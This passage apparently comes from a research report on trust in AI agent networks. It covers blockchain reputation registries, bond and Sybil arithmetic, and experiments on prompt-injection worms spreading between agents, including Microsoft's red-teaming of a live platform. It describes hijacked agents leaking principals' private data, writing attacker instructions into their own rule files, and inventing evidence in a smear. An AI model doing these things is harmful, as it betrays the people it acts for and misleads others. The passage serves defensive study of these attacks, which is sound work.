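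The reputation registry stores a client's score for an agent and up to two labels for what the score measures, such as uptime. The client can put further evidence, such as proof of payment, in a separate file. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's controllers. Clients can withdraw a rating but cannot erase it, and anyone can post a reply. An earlier version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, also required the agent to authorise each client's feedback when accepting the task, so a dishonest agent could presumably have withheld permission from the clients it meant to cheat.

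The validation registry is for independent checks of particular jobs. A validator might run the job again, with its own money at stake if it reports falsely. It might instead check a cryptographic proof or a statement from secure hardware about which program ran, though neither shows that the program's answer was right. Xiong and colleagues studied three blockchains up to May 2026 and found no validation registry in operation on any of them.

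De Rossi and colleagues want security to be proportional to the value at risk, which is low when ordering a pizza and high when making a medical diagnosis. Suppose the first agent to review a contract makes a costly mistake in 5 per cent of cases, and a second review costs 20 dollars and catches 80 per cent of those mistakes. The second review saves on average 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, of the amount at risk, so it pays for itself only when more than 500 dollars is at stake. Below that, the client may as well rely on ratings.

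Under the standard, each client has to choose which reviewers to believe or pay a rating service to choose for it, so there is no single official score. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software kit, instructs developers who request a summary of an agent's ratings to name the reviewers they want to count. EigenTrust's designers have to make a similar choice when they pick the pre-trusted members.

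### How large a bond has to be

A provider that gets a bad record for cheating loses only future business. A bond puts the provider's money at risk immediately, because the provider deposits it before the job and forfeits it for cheating.

Suppose a provider can gain 100 dollars by cheating on a job, and clients catch cheating one time in five. If the bond is *B*, cheating costs the provider *B*/5 on average, so the bond deters cheating only if

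0.2 × *B* > 100, which means *B* > 500.

In general, the bond must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the probability of detection. If clients caught half of all cheating, a bond of more than 200 dollars would be enough.

This calculation assumes that the provider compares average gains and losses, knows how likely detection is, and keeps the 100 dollars even when a client catches it cheating. If it had to return the money, a bond of just over 400 dollars would be enough. The calculation also assumes that whoever holds the bond always seizes it when the provider is caught cheating, and never otherwise. If one honest job in a hundred led to a wrongful forfeit, a 500-dollar bond would cost honest providers an average of 5 dollars a job, which could be more than their profit.

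The calculation also covers only one job at a time. A provider that cheats 50 clients at once gains 5,000 dollars. Its clients are almost certain to catch it, but if the same 500-dollar bond backs every job, it still makes a net gain of 4,500 dollars. Each open job therefore needs its own bond, and a provider with 1,000 open jobs would have to deposit half a million dollars. A bond also doesn't deter someone who has hijacked the agent, although it gives the operator a reason to guard against hijacking.

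A good name works like a second bond. If detection also destroys future profits worth *V*, and *q* is the probability of detection, cheating does not pay when

*q* × (*B* + *V*) > gain.

With the same numbers, a provider whose reputation is worth 400 dollars would need a bond of just over 100 dollars, while a newcomer with no reputation would need the full 500.

Somebody has to decide whether the provider cheated. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a contributor takes up the related question of when to release a payment that a client has deposited in advance, and suggests several options. A panel could vote on the result, a third party that both sides trust could run the job again, or secure hardware could prove that the job ran as agreed. The money could also go to the provider by default unless the client objects in time. Waiting for objections takes little work, but the client may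 not discover a missed liability clause until long after the deadline. ERC-8004 leaves penalties to whichever validation service the parties use.

### A team with more liars than honest members

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested whether scores could protect a group in which most members lie. In their main experiments, five agents running on small open models answered a series of questions together, and three of the five had instructions to slip subtle errors into their answers.

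For each question, the agents draft answers, in most set-ups exchange messages, and revise. A coordinating model then writes the team's answer, taking account of each agent's credibility score, which starts at a default such as 0.5. A stronger model outside the team, GPT-4o mini, grades the answer between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Each score then changes according to

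new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × grade),

where *η* controls how fast scores move. In one example, the judge held an agent 40 per cent responsible for a wrong answer, and the agent's score fell from 0.403 to 0.395. At that rate, it would take about 34 such failures to halve a score, so a liar could do a good deal of damage first.

For teams running on Qwen2.5, adding scores to the same coordinator raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65 to 75.5 per cent. For teams running on Llama 3.2 and arranged in a chain, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points to 43 per cent. Accuracy also rose in most other comparisons, but fell by seven points in one. Simple majority voting did better than the scores on school mathematics. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in working out what each agent had contributed.

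The paper claims that a team can tolerate a majority of adversaries. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the accuracy of teams with scores stayed at about 31 per cent whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while teams without scores never got above 24 per cent. But the questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right, only slightly less than the teams with scores.

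The result also does not contradict the theorem that a group without signatures needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars, because this team could rely on an honest coordinator and judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 as the judge instead, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 team on school mathematics fell by 54 per cent. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code. Teams with scores solved 12 to 16 per cent of these tasks, while a single agent solved 32 per cent before communicating with the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be simpler to give the task to a better judge if one is available. They also warn that their adversaries only followed an instruction to make errors, and that more sophisticated ones might evade the scoring.

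### Where the feedback would come from

In this experiment, a judge with no stake in the outcome gave the teams an immediate verdict on every answer. Reputation scores also suit file-sharing, because anyone who opens a fake file can usually tell. A company that hires a contract-review agent may discover a missed clause two years later, or never, and may leave a good rating in good faith in the meantime. Ratings would therefore reflect the agent's speed and manners more than whether its reviews are correct. A blockchain does not solve this problem because, as Zhu and colleagues stress, it can preserve a record but cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning was right.

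Clients also have little reason to leave ratings, which take effort and mostly benefit others, including competitors. De Rossi and colleagues mention rewards for feedback only as a possible future addition. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely rated each other and the network of ratings was sparse. Few chains of vouching can form from so few ratings. In EigenTrust, a member that has given no good ratings trusts the pre-trusted members by default, so in a sparse network the scores mostly reflect the founders' choice of those members.

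Clients' ratings of an agent may not measure the same thing. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends converting one to five stars into scores from 20 to 100, so three stars become 60. One client might give an agent three stars, while another records 99 because the agent was online 99 per cent of the time. A third client can learn almost nothing from the average of the two scores, 79.5.

A marketplace could get better feedback by paying experts to check a random sample of finished jobs, but clients would then depend on an assessor again.

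### Fake reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many fake identities to outvote, vouch for or smear others. ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent does little to prevent this, because an operator can open more accounts. If 50 real clients have given an agent an average of 40 out of 100, the operator can raise the average to 90 with 250 fake ratings of 100, which would cost 2.50 dollars at a cent each. Ethereum's text states that such attacks remain possible, and Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among most reviewers on all three blockchains.

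One response is to make new accounts harder to create. If each account cost 5 dollars, the 250 fake ratings would cost 1,250 dollars, while an honest client would pay only once. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but honest agents are computers too and would also fail it. Counting only ratings from paid jobs helps less than it seems to, because an operator that hires its own agent gets its money back, minus fees.

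Clients can also ignore reviewers they have no reason to trust, as both EigenTrust and ERC-8004's summaries allow. An attacker then has to earn some trust honestly before exploiting it. In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, some malicious members shared only genuine files and used the trust they earned to vouch for members that shared only fakes. About 500 genuine uploads let the group spread some 5,000 fake files, about twice as many as when every malicious member shared both kinds. The attack works because EigenTrust assumes that members who deal honestly also rate honestly.

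*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal for ERC-8004, would use cryptography to keep members anonymous while stopping them from using the same credential twice. This could limit each person to one vote, but only if the issuer gives each person just one credential.

### Leaving a bad name behind

An agent with a bad record can register under a new name, a tactic known as whitewashing. In the bond formula, *V* is therefore only the difference between what the agent would have earned under its old name and what it will earn under a new one. If clients treat newcomers as well as established agents, *V* is zero and the threat of a bad record does not deter cheating.

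EigenTrust starts every newcomer at zero trust, so a provider with a bad record gains nothing by taking a new name. Suppose an established provider earns 400 dollars a month more than an unknown one, and it takes three months to become established. Starting again then costs 1,200 dollars. If clients catch one fraud in five, the expected loss is 240 dollars, which deters frauds worth up to that amount without any bond. However, honest newcomers also earn less for their first three months, and a fraud worth 10,000 dollars would still pay.

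### Saving up for one large fraud

A patient operator can behave well until somebody entrusts it with something valuable. A review agent might handle 99 small contracts properly and then sell the contents of a 50,000-dollar one. Its score, good transactions minus bad ones, would still be 98. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not address a member that sends a virus once in every hundred requests. In their simulations, malicious members did more damage by providing genuine files half the time than by always cheating, and made 28 per cent of all downloads fake.

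Weighting ratings by the value of the job would help. The 99 small jobs, at 20 dollars each, show only that the agent behaved well with a total of 1,980 dollars at stake. The client can also demand a bond in proportion to the new job's value. If the operator plans to close down afterwards, the bond is the only deterrent, because the operator will no longer need a good reputation.

The operator may also change the system that runs under an agent's name. Ethernal's *The shape shifting agent ERC 8172* describes an agent whose good score earns it access to confidential data. An attacker then redirects its requests to another server. ERC-8172, a proposal from February 2026, would delay changes to an agent's registered details. Clients could reconsider during the delay, but an undeclared change of model would not trigger it.

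### Starting without a record

If clients deal only with agents that have good records, new agents can never build a record of their own. In a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues where members always chose the highest-scoring source, one member ended up serving nearly every request it could answer. A different member won in each run, so much of its lead was probably due to luck.

Kamvar and colleagues instead had members choose each source with a probability proportional to its score, and reserved a 10 per cent chance for sources with a score of zero. This spread the work much more evenly and kept out fake files just as well. But an attacker can take most of the reserved requests by creating many fake identities. If 990 of 1,000 agents with a score of zero belong to one attacker, the ten honest newcomers together get 1 per cent of the reserved requests, or one request in a thousand overall.

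A cheat who returns under a new name can also benefit from any allowance made for newcomers. A fee for each new identity discourages this, but honest newcomers never get the fee back. A newcomer could instead take a test or post a bond, which an honest provider recovers when the job is done. In the earlier example, a provider posting bonds would have to put up 500 dollars for every open job.

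## How far harm spreads, and what slows it

Registries, tests and reputation scores help a client choose which agents to deal with. They help much less if a well-chosen agent can pick up an attacker's instructions from another agent and pass them on. The case for putting containment first therefore depends on how easily compromise spreads and whether the pattern of links between agents changes how far it goes. Experiments since 2024 have repeatedly produced this spread, most recently with 2026 models, and one was run on a live platform inside Microsoft. None measured it among agents of different companies doing ordinary business.

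### Messages that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote a prompt-injection message that made an agent drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole message in its output, where the next agent would read it. A hijacked agent with access to a database could also add stolen records to the message, and a later agent that could run code would send them out.

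The first tests used small teams of agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in which only the first agent read outside documents. When agents saw only part of what earlier agents had written, an attack that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. The self-copying version spread further, but it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than in teams that shared all their messages, because a single agent that ignored it could stop it. GPT-4o was not clearly safer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often tried to follow the instructions and got them wrong.

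Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one hijacked agent. The hijacking message reached every agent in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and every agent in the largest after about 10.7. When agents meet in pairs, the number hijacked can at most double each turn, so even a message that never failed would need four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50. The number of hijacked agents grew roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly as fewer agents were left to hijack.

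The result depended heavily on how the agents' memory worked. Before each conversation, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a language model rated the importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the attacker's message 1.94 on average, and the outbreak died out after about three turns. The message spread through the town only when Lee and Tiwari added text that caused the model to rate it 10.

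Lee and Tiwari then tested a simple defence called tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver can tell it from a user's request. Tagging alone cut the attack's success rate by only 5 per cent. Marking, which adds a special symbol to separate agents' text from users' text, stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent of attacks succeeded after they adapted the message. Tagging and marking together stopped all the attacks. They wrote those attacks by hand, however, and warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

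### Which member does the most damage

An agent can also harm a team by passing on bad work, without hijacking other agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six teams of two to five agents. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and did tasks that included writing code, solving mathematical puzzles and translating. Teams that worked in a line, each agent handing its work to the next, lost an average of 23.7 points out of 100. Teams of equals lost 10.5, and teams with a senior agent that compared the others' work lost 5.5.

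That advantage depends on the senior agent being honest. In the main tests, the researchers corrupted a debater or a problem-solver, not the agent that gave the final answer. They examined other roles in a smaller test, where a team with a planner, a solver and a critic answered mathematical puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under two ways of creating faults.

| Faulty agents | Researchers altered the agents' messages | Researchers told the agents to make errors |
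|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
| Solver | 20 | 16 |
| Solver and critic | 14 | 14 |
| Solver and planner | 12 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the planner does the most damage because its mistakes misdirect everyone else. The puzzle set has only 50 questions, so the gap between 14 and 12 per cent is a single question. The gap between 14 and 2 per cent is six questions, which is better evidence. The researchers also never corrupted the planner alone in this team. In two coding teams where they did corrupt one agent at a time, corrupting the agent that assigned the work lowered the score by four or five points more than corrupting the one that wrote the code. If this holds for contract reviews, a company should protect its planning agent before the translation agent at the end of the chain.

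*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, the 2025 study in which groups tolerated six malicious members out of seven, also varied agents' positions. In one arrangement, a central agent exchanged messages with six outer ones. The group answered nine of ten safety questions correctly when the only good agent was in the centre, but only one when that agent was on the outside. On ten mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were nine and eight. The "malicious" agents were running on a weaker model, and the researchers had chosen questions that it tended to get wrong. The study therefore measures mainly how far a better answer spreads, rather than what an attacker could do.

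In a second experiment, agents adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour scored higher on an internal measure of confidence. The correct answer reached all seven agents when every agent was linked to every other, three when they were linked in a line, and two when a weak agent was at the centre. These results match what would happen if the answer travelled only from the good agent to its direct neighbours.

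Extra links helped in that experiment, but Huang and colleagues found signs that they can hurt. When one agent in a group of four was faulty, scores on their puzzles fell by 8 to 12 points if all four exchanged answers and by 6 to 8 points if the group had a leader. The difference amounts to one or two questions. Links carry both corrections and errors, so their effect probably depends on whether agents can tell them apart. That is easier with a sum, which an agent can redo, than with an accusation against a stranger, which it has little chance of checking.

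### Larger simulations and newer models

Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents when nobody is attacking them. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a social network of 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. Each agent had a made-up private profile of the person it worked for. About 2,500 of the 111,000 posts and replies revealed private information. Replies did so 12.8 per cent of the time when the previous reply had revealed something private, and 1.6 per cent of the time when it had not.

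Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion, but the topic of conversation could explain much of it. Agents revealed private details in more than 16 per cent of items in a community for introductions and less than 2 per cent in some technical ones. Suppose 5 per cent of replies appear in communities where agents leak 16 per cent of the time, and the rest appear where agents leak 1 per cent of the time. Even if no agent imitates another, 7.9 per cent of replies that follow a leak will also leak, compared with 1.6 per cent of other replies. To measure imitation, the researchers would have to compare replies within the same community, or add leaks to some threads at random.

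*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a more direct test, from September, on personal assistants that cannot contact each other. An assistant reads a document containing the attacker's instructions and saves them to its memory. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant adds the instructions to it, and the reader's assistant then picks them up. In the main version of the attack, each assistant also sends its new documents to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the instructions. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

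The researchers had an AI agent refine the attack separately for each model, with no fixed limit on attempts, then tested it on new documents and tasks. The figures therefore reflect what a determined attacker might achieve against a known model. They also depend on assistants being able to send files to unfamiliar internet addresses. OpenClaw, the popular open-source agent program used in the tests, lets agents fetch pages from any public address by default. If a company blocks unknown addresses, the assistants have to reproduce the instructions from memory and tend to lose or reword part of them at every step.

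Attempts to keep agents separate can also fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated during the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### A worm in widely used software

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on a private network. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations at the time. The attack gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into the file that sets its rules of behaviour. The agent then loads these instructions every time it starts, carries them out, and passes them to other agents in shared chats.

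The researchers ran 2,250 trials, combining three routes of infection, three harmful actions and five language models. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of them. The success rate was highest, at 82 per cent, when a hijacked agent recommended a malicious skill for others to install. In the simple model of spread, where *R* is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection, a 63 per cent chance would put *R* above 1 if each hijacked agent reached at least two others. Infections passed through up to five agents in a row. As with the shared documents, chains that relied on agents repeating text tended to break because the models reworded it. A skill or web page doesn't get reworded in this way, because every victim fetches the same copy.

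OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that could break the cycle. For this attack, at least, the main obstacle to containment was getting people to use the available controls.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on agents that had already been active for weeks. More than 100 agents, each acting on behalf of a person, used an internal platform. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, arrange meetings, transfer money and trade goods. As protections, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited their use of tools, and blocked those with too many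 downvotes from using some tools.

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that told it to reveal its principal's private wallet data and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and revealed the data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the limit on the agents' actions stopped it. It led to more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. The wait between forum posts did not slow the spread, since the instructions travelled by private message.

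Each agent passed the message to only one other, so *R* could not exceed 1 and the attack could spread only as a chain. A version that told each agent to contact two others might have grown, although the extra messages would also have used up the agents' allowances sooner. Six successes in six attempts do not prove that nearly every agent would comply. If each agent had an independent 61 per cent chance of complying, all six would still comply in about one test in twenty. Microsoft Research does not explain how it chose the six.

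Even so, this result counts against relying on registration alone. The six agents that passed the message on were established members of the platform, acting for known people, so an identity check would have admitted them all.

In the second attack, a smear, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented evidence against the target, including a claim that it had been looking for ways to gain access. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

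The smear spread less widely than the number of comments suggests. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, or 36 per cent, and the researchers had prompted some of the others. But the invented evidence would be a serious problem for any reputation system. A client that looked up the target would find many apparently independent complaints. The attacker never posted, so it risked neither its own rating nor any bond, and the agent that made the accusation had acted without its principal's approval.

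For the third attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. The accounts separately contacted an agent about a nonexistent audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. When the agent tried to check the story with them, it was asking the attacker. This is a small Sybil attack that targets an agent's judgement instead of a rating.

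One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately, a summary of each conversation, and the number and times of the messages. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could affect everything it did afterwards. Other agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research says that many agents complied but doesn't give a rate. Registration could have given the agents a reason to doubt the messages if the platform had tied every account to a verified person and shown that one person controlled all three accounts.

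In the last attack, the researchers hid their role by asking one agent to befriend a second and report what it learned. The go-between wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding the request, and within five messages the second agent had revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. To the second agent, the go-between looked like a helpful colleague. A filter that searches for copies of a known malicious message would find nothing, because no copy reached the second agent. Someone would have to trace messages across the whole platform to find out who started the exchange.

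A few agents became more cautious as the attacks continued. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general order to protect private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later repeated the statement's language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports that new agents adopted the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

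In the simple model of spread, this would lower the chance that each contact leads to infection. The size of the effect is unclear because Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates and had no comparison platform without the statement. The cautious habits also spread in much the same way as the smear, through a popular post that other agents took seriously. An attacker could promote a false safety rule in the same way.

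### Defences with measured results

Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can forward a message, quarantining suspected outbreaks and keeping better records of who told what to whom, but it did not test these measures. Other researchers have tested defences in smaller systems, and some of those defences had large effects.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences together. They told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong, and they added an inspector agent that read and corrected all messages between agents. A coding team whose agents worked in sequence solved 76.2 per cent of problems with no faulty member and 43.3 per cent with one. Adding both defences to the team with the faulty member raised the figure to 75 per cent. But no test included a compromised inspector, and an attacker who controlled the inspector could alter every message in the team.

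*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) illustrates that risk in groups of six agents exchanging claims, where a corrupted verifier did more harm than corrupted ordinary members. When one ordinary member spread false claims, the study estimated *R* at 1.05. A defence that adjusted to the group's behaviour lowered *R* to 0.82 and raised accuracy from 78.6 to 83.8 per cent. In the simple model, an *R* of 0.82 still means an average of 5.6 cases before the outbreak dies out.

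Instructions can help too, but how much depends on the model. Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents on a frozen copy of their social network, often with added posts that made sharing secrets look normal. Telling the agents to keep private details to themselves cut posts and replies that leaked information by 79 per cent for GPT-5, 24 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 20 per cent for GPT-4o. A language model judged what counted as a leak, and the researchers treat the totals as upper limits.

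*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tested worms on three unnamed agent programs. Access controls did not stop the worms, because they spread through the agents' own files, which the agents were allowed to write to. A permission scheme protects an agent's rule file only if somebody has decided that the agent shouldn't be able to change it. The researchers' own defence, which targets instructions that are stored and later read back, blocked every attack they had demonstrated and left legitimate work intact. This fits with the sandbox's success against AgentWorm, since both measures interrupt the step that lets an infection persist.

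These results are encouraging, but in most cases the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks. Marking looked perfect in Lee and Tiwari's tests until they tried to defeat it. Defences that a language model has to interpret, such as tags and instructions, seem most vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. A blocked internet address or a fixed limit on messages doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it should be more reliable, but an attacker may still find another route.

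### What would settle the question

The experiments show that compromise can spread between agents, but they are little help in estimating how often it would, because researchers looked for attacks that worked and reported those. Microsoft's worm test involved six agents, and the main experiments on team structure used seven or fewer. Several of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago. The tests with 2026 models suggest that the problem persists, but nobody ran the same attack on old and new models under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether agents are becoming harder to infect.

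The evidence on network structure is weaker still. It comes mostly from experiments on small teams of agents that made mistakes, not on large networks in which agents hijacked each other. None of these experiments tested the simple model's prediction that a few very well-connected agents can greatly increase *R*. For now, it is reasonable to turn on sandboxes, block unknown internet addresses and limit how often agents forward messages, because these steps also reduce the damage from a single bad agent. There is less support for rearranging a whole network or moving money from entry checks to containment.

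A better experiment would compare many separate networks, each with the same mix of current models, tasks and private data. Several operators would run the agents in each network, and they could not inspect each other's systems. The researchers would randomly give some networks only entry checks, some only containment, some both and some neither. They would also vary whether the first compromised agent was well connected or on the edge. An independent team of attackers would know the defences and have a fixed budget. The researchers would measure how many other agents each compromised agent then compromised, how much data and money was lost, and how much useful work the network still completed.

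The number of networks matters more than their size, because one outbreak may die out by chance while another under the same rules reaches every agent. Suppose large outbreaks occur in half of the networks that have only entry checks and a quarter of those that have only containment. Researchers would need about 58 networks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and Microsoft had only one network. If *R* stayed above 1 with entry checks alone, but containment brought it below 1 without much loss of useful work, containment should come first. If *R* were below 1 without either, outbreaks would usually stay small, and more of the effort should go into keeping bad agents out.

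## What open registries have let in

Trying to keep bad agents out helps only if registries can distinguish them from good ones. Most of the evidence so far comes from registries that admit almost anyone. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents' identities and ratings, lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate one. Registries of skills are even busier, and security researchers have found working malware in them. This is good evidence about what gets into a registry that doesn't screen entries, fair evidence about automated scanners, and much weaker evidence about registries that check every applicant.

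### Registrations with nothing behind them

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
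| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7 per cent, had a valid file listing at least one service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live, but they counted what the files declared, so the number of agents that would answer a request is probably lower. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of registrations had no link to a file, and operators had created nearly half of the registrations in batches of up to 182. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but the files were often copies. The same description of a trading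 agent was repeated for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) shows a similar pattern among the first 10,000 agents, which operators registered within eight hours on launch day. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a file, and only 72 of the links led to a file Liu could read.

A registration may be empty for harmless reasons. Developers may reserve an identity before their agent is ready, and some of the largest holders are platforms that register agents for their users. One of them, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to separate addresses. Neither dataset includes a count of hostile agents. The figures do show that a listing is almost useless as a signal, since a planning agent that picked a registration at random would find a declared service about one time in fourteen.

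### Reviewers with the same source of money

Ratings could make up for a registry that admits everyone, because clients could ignore any agent without a good record. But this works only if the reviewers are independent of each other, and most reviewers on ERC-8004 may not be.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing how reviewers' accounts were funded. An account needs a small amount of currency before it can post a rating, and the blockchain permanently records which account sent it. They found the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to an origin. If account A funded B, and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. They flagged reviewers that shared an origin as suspected Sybils and linked groups across chains when the same address appeared on more than one.

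Accounts with the same first funder can have different owners. Two strangers who bought currency from the same exchange could share a first funder, and Xiong and colleagues do not mention removing exchanges' accounts. They also had no list of known Sybils to check the method against. But the method also misses an attacker who funds each account from a different source, and the main count left out accounts that received their first money from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

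The largest groups of reviewers are unlikely to have acted alike by coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These ratings made up about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73 per cent of them gave the same score, 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

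These accounts were almost certainly not independent, but they were not necessarily all fraudulent. A company might use 20 accounts to test agents automatically and post the results. Liu found that a single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents, and warns against treating such concentration as proof of malice. The distinction matters less to a client, who would mistake one party's opinion for 20 independent ones in either case.

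### What is left, and what a good score costs

Without the flagged ratings, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have none left. Across the three chains, about 6,000 agents, or 3.5 per cent of those registered, would still have a rating from an unflagged reviewer.

Among agents that still had ratings after those from flagged reviewers were removed, the flagged reviewers had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The increase on Ethereum was larger, at 16 points, for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which clients are most likely to hire. Who would gain from the pattern on BNB Smart Chain is less obvious, and it looks more like automated posting than paid promotion. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on the two chains were essentially unrelated.

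ERC-8004 leaves each client to choose which reviewers to believe, rather than average every rating, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating the reviewers did not yet exist. Such a system would also have little evidence to use, since at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had made no payment of the kind that agents there usually accept, although some may have used a free service. Ratings that claimed a payment were no more reliable, since Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 per cent of those on Base, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

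Faking a record is also very cheap. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest score is 100, raising the average to a target *τ* takes

*k* = *n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent on each chain needed only one.

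An attacker may need fewer ratings than that, because the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a competitor could bring that average down to zero with one rating of about −155,000. Capping scores would prevent this but would not stop the cheap perfect ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction, though they have not tested these changes.

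Few clients have had much to lose so far. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but nobody has yet shown that the fake ratings caused losses. The validation registry, which the standard's designers intended for larger jobs, was still missing from all three chains in mid-May, so the strictest part of the design remains untested.

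### When a platform cannot tell whose agent is whose

Researchers can see which accounts on a blockchain share a funder, but that information is missing for Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that a badly configured database had left Moltbook's records open to outsiders. The records included access keys for about 1.5 million agents but listed only about 17,000 people as their owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook also had no reliable way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person running a script.

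With 88 accounts per person, votes and follower counts are poor evidence of what independent parties think. A reader could not tell whether ten agents that praised a tool had ten owners or one. Microsoft exploited the same weakness on a small scale in its network test, using three accounts that vouched for each other.

The exposed keys were a different problem because they undermined even genuine identities. Anyone who copied the platform's whole store of keys could impersonate everybody on it, whereas a thief with one provider's key can impersonate only that provider. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of hearing about it. Replacing keys stops further misuse, but it can't establish who wrote the posts that appeared while the keys were exposed.

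### Malware in skill registries

Registries of skills offer better evidence about hostile entrants because researchers can open a skill and see what it does. These registries matter for networks of agents because an agent that loads a malicious skill is compromised, whoever its principal is. Their operators must also decide whether to list something from a stranger, as operators of agent registries do.

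The share of malicious skills is not an estimate of the share of malicious agents. A skill should be easier to check than a third-party agent because its files are open to inspection, unlike a remote agent's software. But a skill is also more attractive to thieves, because it often runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions.

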